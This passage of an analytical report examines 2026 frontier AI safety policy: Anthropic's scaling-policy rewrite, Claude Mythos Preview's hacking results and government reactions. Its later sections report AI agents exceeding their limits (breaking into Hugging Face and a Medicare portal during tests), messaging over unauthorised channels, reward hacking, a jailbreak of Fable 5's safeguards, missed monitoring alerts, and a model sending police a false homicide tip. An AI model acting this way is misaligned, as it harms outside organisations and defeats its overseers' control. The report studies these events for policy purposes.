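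Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

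The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this had mostly not happened. The test results were too uncertain to make a strong case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

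Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors continued, according to Futurism. Williams and Freund also report an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause.

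Anthropic replaced the pledge with two sets of safeguards, one that it will maintain whatever other developers do and one that it recommends for the whole industry. It also promised a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead with them. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will publicly grade its progress toward them.

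Many of the critics felt misled. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied there that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if competitors didn't adopt similar commitments. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

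Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic was now relying on whatever arguments it found reasonable. Williams and Freund worried that a risk report is unlikely to prompt others to act, whereas a public pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have done so. They also thought that if only collective action could solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. They still narrowly favoured the change, because they had never expected the company to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break.

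Their preference is reasonable, but they concede a great deal by holding it. The pledge was supposed to matter when a pause would be expensive and competitors would carry on, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected those conditions.

Anthropic's log of the policy's versions shows that in April it added a clarification to version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

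### A threshold that moved

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research changed in the same rewrite. The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This document would identify the main risks from a model with bad goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that the level was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a more demanding one, which requires AI to make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. The company no longer promised an affirmative case at any level.

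Anthropic had other reasons for rewriting the policy, and the dates don't prove that it moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. It had also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, which addressed some of the same issues. But a threshold can't constrain a company much if the company can replace it just as a model approaches it.

Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the later threshold by the end of METR's study. Under version 3.0, crossing it commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its public list, though it describes those goals as non-binding.

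### Safeguards, delays and one shelved release

The four designations in the table led to filters, security controls, delays and restricted access, but none kept a model from customers. Several of these measures came before the company was sure it needed them.

The closest case to a halt is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved Astra's planned October public release in late September 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to a Reuters account of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. Astra had never tried to attack the surrounding security systems in simulated hacking tests, whereas GPT‑5.6 Sol had done so 56% of the time.

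The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test can stop a release, at least for a time. But that test concerned the model's tendencies, not the capabilities on which the High and Critical levels are based. Shelving a release is also a smaller step than ending a model's development.

A simple calculation helps explain why thresholds have led to safeguards more readily than to halts. Let p be the chance that a model really has the dangerous ability, L the loss the company expects if the model has it and the company does nothing, and S the cost of acting. If acting would prevent the loss, it pays when

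S < p × L, or equivalently p > S/L

Suppose L is 100. A filter that costs 2 is worth adding if the company thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the model has the ability. A halt that costs 60, because competitors take the lead, is worth it only if the company puts that chance above 60%. A company that is still unsure after biology tests will therefore often have reason to add the filter, but seldom to halt.

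In this calculation, L is the company's own loss. An epidemic or a failed power grid would cause far greater losses for everyone else than for the developer, so even a company that calculates honestly will act less often than the public would want. Bengio and colleagues called for legal requirements and liability partly to close that gap. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that when Opus 4 came out, the United States had no binding rules for frontier models and company policies were voluntary.

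### Companies that grade their own tests

In an if-then policy, the company that receives the warning also chooses the threshold, runs and scores the test, and decides what the result means. Anthropic's documents show how much this leaves to the company's judgment, largely because Anthropic publishes more detail than most companies.

On one programming task, Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, or about 33%. Anthropic had decided that a rate below 20% would let it rule out the ability to do software work that takes a person two to eight hours. It concluded that the task had become too easy to be useful for ruling this out, and relied instead on another set of problems, where Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42, short of the threshold of more than half. Dropping a test that has become too easy is often sensible, but an outsider would be more comfortable if someone other than the developer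 had made that choice.

Opus 4 also scored 0.355 on a set of AI research tasks, lower than the older Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected this was because it had tuned the instructions for the older model. Both scores were well below the 0.6 that would have required a closer look, but a low score can evidently result from how the testers set up the task. Further evidence came from a few of the company's own technical staff, who agreed that Opus 4 could not replace a junior researcher.

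Anthropic can change its rules as well as interpret them. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished some tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published each change, and each has a defensible explanation, but no outside body had to approve them.

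Developers also choose which tests to run, and a test can't trigger safeguards if it isn't run. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic as having run a controlled trial of AI help with bioweapons, but listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Developers who check a threshold only before release will also miss an ability that a customer adds later with software tools. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, which found a previously unknown software flaw. Many outside groups have since built systems that help find such flaws.

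The main argument for letting developers run the tests is that they have access to the model first. OpenAI tests models for dangerous abilities during training, and it could report on Astra weeks before release because it had the model when nobody outside the company could use it. A regulator who waited for the finished product would have lost those weeks and any chance to make the training itself safer.

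Outside testers also depend on what the company gives them. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system apparently changed and began answering after one short reasoning step instead of a long chain of searches. Its scores on some questions fell below those of the older o3 model. SecureBio noticed the change, but a less experienced group might have reported that the agent was weak.

Developers' early access to their models is a reason for them to run tests, but outsiders can also run tests and help interpret the results. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to make companies give outside auditors deep access from the start of development. Anthropic has taken a smaller step. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in overseeing the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

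## Claude Mythos Preview and the reaction of spring and summer 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic had found the model so good at breaking into software that it wanted to give the owners of important systems a head start on securing them. The US Treasury secretary warned bank executives about the model the same day. Within ten weeks, the US government had set up a scheme for testing such models and then forced two of Anthropic's newer models off the market. This is the clearest case so far of an AI capability alert followed by fast official action.

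### Whom Anthropic told first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, allowed an attacker to remotely crash any machine running it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was on a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

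Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws, so Anthropic gave them the model first. Eleven organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined it in Project Glasswing, and over 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted its partners to repair their systems by then. It promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and a public report within 90 days, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

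*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also proposes telling defenders first, but through a government clearinghouse, whereas Anthropic itself chose whom to tell. Anthropic withheld the model, saying it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs and planned to test them on a less risky model. In its announcement, it didn't cite a threshold in its safety policy as the reason.

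By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). These figures don't show how many were repaired. People still have to confirm each flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it, so the list of unfixed flaws may grow if the model finds them faster than people can fix them.

### What the British institute found

AISI got early access to Mythos Preview. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model directly with earlier ones.

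The main result in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* comes from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that runs from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

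In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the increase could easily be luck. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to finish, so it probably was better. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so a careful test can be out of date within weeks even when the model's name stays the same.

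Both simulations were easier than a real attack. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model can't reliably do so, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

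### Official responses from April to June

The table lists the main official actions and places each on the scale from statement to sanction.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | The US Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair warn bank executives | Between a statement and a request |
| April 10 | The Bank of Canada discusses the risk with major banks | Between a statement and a request |
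| June 2 | President Trump orders agencies to set up voluntary testing | Voluntary commitment, for developers |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from using two Anthropic models | Binding order against one company |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Voluntary commitment |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the June 12 order | End of the binding order |

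Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of several of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reports that Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting in a television interview.

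The dates suggest that officials responded less than a day after Anthropic's announcement, but they already knew about the model. Anthropic said on April 7 that it had been discussing Mythos Preview's abilities with the US government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributes the bank meeting to those discussions. The actual response time runs from the first private briefing, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't date.

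Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic described the restriction as its own decision. Both accounts can be true, but if officials asked for the restriction, it was partly a government response to the alert, and an earlier response than the bank meeting.

Other central banks responded within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks and financial firms that Friday, and the Bank of England planned to ask bank and insurance executives how they were preparing. None of these meetings imposed requirements, though banks have good reason to follow even informal suggestions from their regulators. AISI used its results to urge all organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre's scheme for basic protection.

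### The executive order

Trump signed the executive order on June 2, eight weeks after the announcement. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises the order's two main parts. The Treasury would set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could voluntarily work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Agencies would also write a classified test of cyber ability, and a model that scored high enough would be classed as a "covered frontier model".

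Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model before its release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency would write the test, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Rubin, Gass and colleagues report in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the agencies had until August 1 to work out the details, and that Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

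The order binds government agencies but is voluntary for developers. It was still a large change for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office. Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026) names the emergence of new frontier models as the catalyst. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate between officials worried about cyberattacks and others who didn't want to hold the industry back.

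The April announcement probably caused this order, or at least determined its timing. The administration had resisted federal oversight of AI until then. Anthropic later said that it had worked with the government on the order's approach for ten weeks before June 30, so that work would have begun around April 21, two weeks after the announcement. But if Anthropic had stayed silent, officials might have received much the same warning about a month later, because by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview.

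### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few trusted Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that blocked requests for help with hacking.

Three days later, at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government used export controls, which can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. These rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality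 in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, but the evidence that it existed does not come only from Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the June 30 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence.

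Amazon raised the alert that led to the order. Its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight that Anthropic tested could write the same code.

If Anthropic is right, the government took two commercial models off the market over something close to a false alarm. But the comparison is Anthropic's own, and officials had reason to worry. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept the more dangerous abilities from the public. A small gap in those safeguards could have been the first sign of a larger one, and the government had no quick way to find out.

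Officials relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, they let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter that day, Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Four days later, he removed the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The department dropped its licence requirement because of these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

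The order was the strongest response of the year but the one least directly connected to the April announcement, since a new report prompted it. Still, officials might have ignored a minor bypass if they hadn't already believed that the model behind the safeguards was dangerous.

There is also a political explanation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were fighting in court. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a group critical of the president, argues that this history leaves little reason to trust the administration's motives, but concedes that another administration might have done the same. Two facts suggest that retaliation was not the only motive. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general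 release as soon as possible, and OpenAI, which had no similar dispute with the Pentagon, also had to change its plans.

On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but the government had asked for the change. Officials approved a wider release on July 8. The request counts as voluntary on the scale, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best models, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. The executive order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models, but the Center for American Progress argues that the government was by then requiring one in practice.

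The government reportedly finished its voluntary testing scheme in early August and kept it secret. Groups from both left and right have asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Until the government releases it, outsiders can't tell what result would lead officials to delay a model. Mengesha found the same weakness in the companies' own policies.

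Anthropic also complained in June that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its proposal would score each technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves to the attacker, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison holds. It isn't ideal for a company to propose the standard for judging its own products, but officials who receive a report of such a technique currently have none to use.

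### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

Officials treated Mythos Preview as a break with what came before. Whether it was one depends on the measure.

Claude Mythos Preview was well above the trend on AISI's cyber tasks but much closer to it on general software work. When AISI added the model to METR's results, the doubling time changed only from 4.2 months to 4. One model can't move a trend line very far, so this doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was exactly on it. But a huge leap in general ability should have moved the line more.

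These results fit together if gains in general ability were especially useful for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI holds roughly this view, that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of improvements in programming and in working independently. If so, a government that had followed the charts of general ability could have expected a model like Mythos Preview in 2026, though it probably couldn't have predicted the month.

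The way AISI's main test works also makes steady progress look abrupt. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance q of getting through each of the 32 steps, and that one failure ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is

P(finish) = q³²

At q = 0.90, the model finishes about 3% of the time and would most likely never finish in ten attempts. At q = 0.96, it finishes about 27% of the time, or roughly 3 attempts in 10. A modest gain in reliability therefore takes the result from no successes by any model to a first success that makes the news. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the rise in the average number of steps completed, from 16 to 22, better shows the size of the improvement than the rise in complete takeovers, from zero to three.

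The sudden result still matters in practice, because an attack that stops after 31 of 32 steps may do little damage. Officials therefore have good reason to worry more about the first complete takeover than about the steady progress towards it.

### Why the slower warnings got less attention

AISI had been measuring the same danger for months, and its February estimate showed AI cyber ability doubling much faster than its November estimate had. Yet no central bank is known to have summoned banks over either estimate. This seems to strongly support the idea that institutions react to sudden signals and ignore gradual ones.

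The February estimate stayed inside the British government until May, so American officials and the public had no chance to react to it before Mythos Preview arrived. Only the November figure, which described a slower trend, allows a fair comparison.

Apart from its suddenness, the April alert also differed from AISI's estimates in how easily its recipients could act on it. A bank can't tell from a doubling time what it should do next. A flaw in a particular line of FFmpeg is about as specific as a set of coordinates in the Amazon, and FFmpeg's maintainers can repair it. Anthropic also gave its partners a tool for finding more flaws, as the programme in Peru gave forest monitors phones and training along with their alerts.

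Withholding the model probably also made the warning more convincing, because Anthropic gave up immediate sales. Meyer found that officials heed warners who take a risk themselves, as Anthropic did. Anthropic persuaded the Treasury while fighting the Pentagon in court, so it evidently did not need a good relationship with the government as a whole. Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was the stability of the banking system and was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute.

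All of these differences would affect the response in the same direction, and there is only one case, so nobody can tell how much of the response was due to suddenness. A better comparison would need two equally specific warnings, one about a jump and one about a slow rise. The April case suggests that AISI could easily improve the slow warnings by listing, with each new estimate, the systems at risk and the people responsible for them.

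### Marketing or evidence

Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for it. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* accepts that there could be some truth in the suspicion of a publicity stunt, but says it would be naive to dismiss the warning, because AISI's tests support it. The programmer Simon Willison took a similar view on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

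A commercial motive doesn't make the claim false, and there was a fair amount of evidence that Anthropic couldn't easily have produced if it were exaggerating. The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux were real, and the maintainers repaired them. For many flaws that nobody had yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description. When the company releases the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic had the details in April. This prevents it from adding discoveries afterwards, although readers can't judge how serious a flaw is until they see the description.

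AISI's test is the best evidence because AISI chose the tasks and had already given them to other models. It confirms that Mythos Preview is an improvement over Opus 4.6. But it covers only attacks on weakly defended networks, and it doesn't confirm Anthropic's broader claim that such models can now outdo nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

The most useful check is the one Anthropic applied to Amazon's report in June, when it gave the same problem to weaker models, found that they could solve it too, and concluded that the finding was no reason for alarm. An independent researcher could do the same with the flaws from April. If older models can find most of them when pointed at the right code, much of Mythos Preview's success came from the effort Anthropic put into searching. If they can't, the alarm was justified. A fair test would have to make each model search whole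 programs, though, because knowing where to look is a large part of the skill.

GPT-5.5's results weaken any claim that Mythos Preview was unique, but they also support Anthropic's prediction that other models would soon have similar abilities. Glasswing therefore gave defenders only a short head start.

### Mythos 5.1 and the limits of voluntary testing

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners without first letting AISI test it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that this was the first major model withheld from AISI before launch and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic didn't explain its decision. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which also draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that some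 British officials suspected the US government had asked for it, but nobody has confirmed this.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic, and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On September 25, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model within a month, and that OpenAI might do the same with its next one. The EU's cybersecurity agency had even less access. It began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, when Anthropic had already replaced that model with a newer one.

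The British government lost detection, the first of the chain's four links, because a company in another country changed its mind. Brazil, by contrast, could detect deforestation by satellite without permission from the people clearing the forest. American officials may still learn what Mythos 5.1 can do, but Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. AISI's public report in April also gave outsiders their best means of judging whether Anthropic was exaggerating, and they have no such report for Mythos 5.1 from before its launch.

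Developers may also have become less willing to volunteer their models for AISI's tests. In June, a report that one American company shared with the US government led to the shutdown of another company's models for 18 days. That gives developers a reason to be careful about who examines their next models, particularly if the examiner publishes the results.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", and called on governments to make independent testing mandatory. Britain could require any company that sells a model there to have it tested. But Anthropic approves each customer for Mythos 5.1, so it could avoid a British test by approving nobody in Britain.

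## The agent break-ins of summer 2026

AISI had tested Mythos Preview on simulated, undefended networks. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into a real company's systems. Agents are AI models that use software tools to work through long tasks by themselves. Institutions now had incident reports to respond to as well as capability alerts, and each report gave them dates, a victim and a company to question.

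The July victim was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers outside the test, and between July 11 and 13 they attacked Hugging Face in search of those answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and the attack didn't raise their scores.

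Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that the agents were its own. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced this and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, in breaches dating back to April. Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Both disclosures came in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which may have prompted the companies to search their own records.

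Another case took even longer to come to light. On June 18, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article critical of the large developers, describes the access as part of the agents' months of probing government databases, which nobody had asked them to do.

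### How long each response took

| Incident | What followed | Date in 2026 | Days since the incident began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | July 16 | 5 |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI identifies its agents as the source | July 20 | 9 |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI announces a training pause | August 18 | 38 |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports | August 26 | 46 |
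| Hugging Face | The US Federal Trade Commission demands documents | October 14 | 95 |
| Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI becomes aware of the access | August | 44–74 |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI tells the Australian government | September 10 | 84 |
| Medicare portal | An Australian inquiry holds a hearing | October 6 | 110 |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Anthropic discloses the breaches | July 30 | 91–120 |

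OpenAI acted before the pause announcement, so its delay was shorter than 38 days. It began stopping the tests on July 19, when its own monitoring raised an alarm, and by July 28 it had switched off the model that did most of the damage.

Hugging Face was quick because it was watching its own systems and had an interest in stopping the intruder. The Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it, which took between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. The suspended American methane programme, by comparison, would give an outside group 15 days to report a leak it had detected.

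The federal government had acted much faster in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models three days after their release, over a gap in the safeguards that may have been minor. After an actual break-in at Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission took 95 days to send subpoenas. The difference makes some sense. An order could take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market at once, but OpenAI had already switched off the main model behind the Hugging Face attack and had never planned to release it. With no product to withdraw, officials had to find out how OpenAI ran its internal tests, which takes longer.

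### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least two chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw some agents exchanging messages through a channel they weren't supposed to use and others reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant those messages were. They made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed.

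On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents. On-call staff investigated and decided they didn't need to stop the test, Axios reports.

In the four-link chain, detection worked both times. The May observation failed at delivery because it didn't reach the people handling security in July. The June alert reached staff who could have acted on it, but they chose not to. That alert is one of the best-documented cases of a specific AI warning that failed at the decision link, and it is unusually clear what a different decision would have changed. If the staff had stopped the test and kept it closed until they understood the messages, these agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face in July.

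OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response, although the June alert looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, since security staff see many alerts that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI also found that a monitoring system that reads the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already used this system elsewhere but had not been running it on these tests.

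Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. The change is easy to justify with the calculation used earlier for company thresholds. If a break-in is 100 times as harmful as pausing a test, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds 1%. Stopping a test for an afternoon is far less disruptive than halting the development of a model, so staff could realistically do it often.

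OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). Both missed warnings came before that week, so OpenAI remains the main source on why its staff didn't act on them.

### What older warnings had changed

Researchers had described this kind of failure, called reward hacking, for at least ten years. It means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI gives the example of an old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, lists reward hacking among five problems to solve. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, links to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016.

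These warnings had some effect. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in finding and correcting reward hacks, and companies now monitor much of what their agents do. But OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for prying into systems they were supposed to leave alone, which may have made the main model in the attack more likely to pry.

AISI had warned more recently about hacking skill, but its April tests did not show how a model would perform against a well-defended system. OpenAI concluded in July that the abilities AISI had measured apply in the real world. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intruders only after they had got in.

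So the industry had warnings about both the motive and the ability, but OpenAI still didn't give its internal tests the protection it gave its products. Most of the safeguards that companies adopted after crossing their thresholds in 2025 and early 2026 applied to models that customers would use. A research model that OpenAI never meant to sell could do serious damage without those safeguards ever taking effect.

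### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI gave two separate reasons for its stricter safeguards, the break-in and Astra's hacking ability. The break-in probably caused part of the delay, but Astra's hacking ability might have caused some of it even without the break-in.

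In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, and it again paused training of its most capable models. Sam Altman told CNBC on September 29 that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). OpenAI had just shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

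Anthropic also paused some training in August, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune's AI newsletter. In November, it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and put new frontier releases on hold. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the November delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wanted time to protect the new model against theft and improve its behaviour. If that is accurate, Anthropic acted on what it expected the next model to be able to do, a rare example of a developer making a sacrifice in response to a capability alert.

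The pauses did not end the incidents. In October, it emerged that Anthropic's models had tried to access government websites and that one had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Not all competitors slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose much of any lead it has by waiting.

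### The Senate investigation

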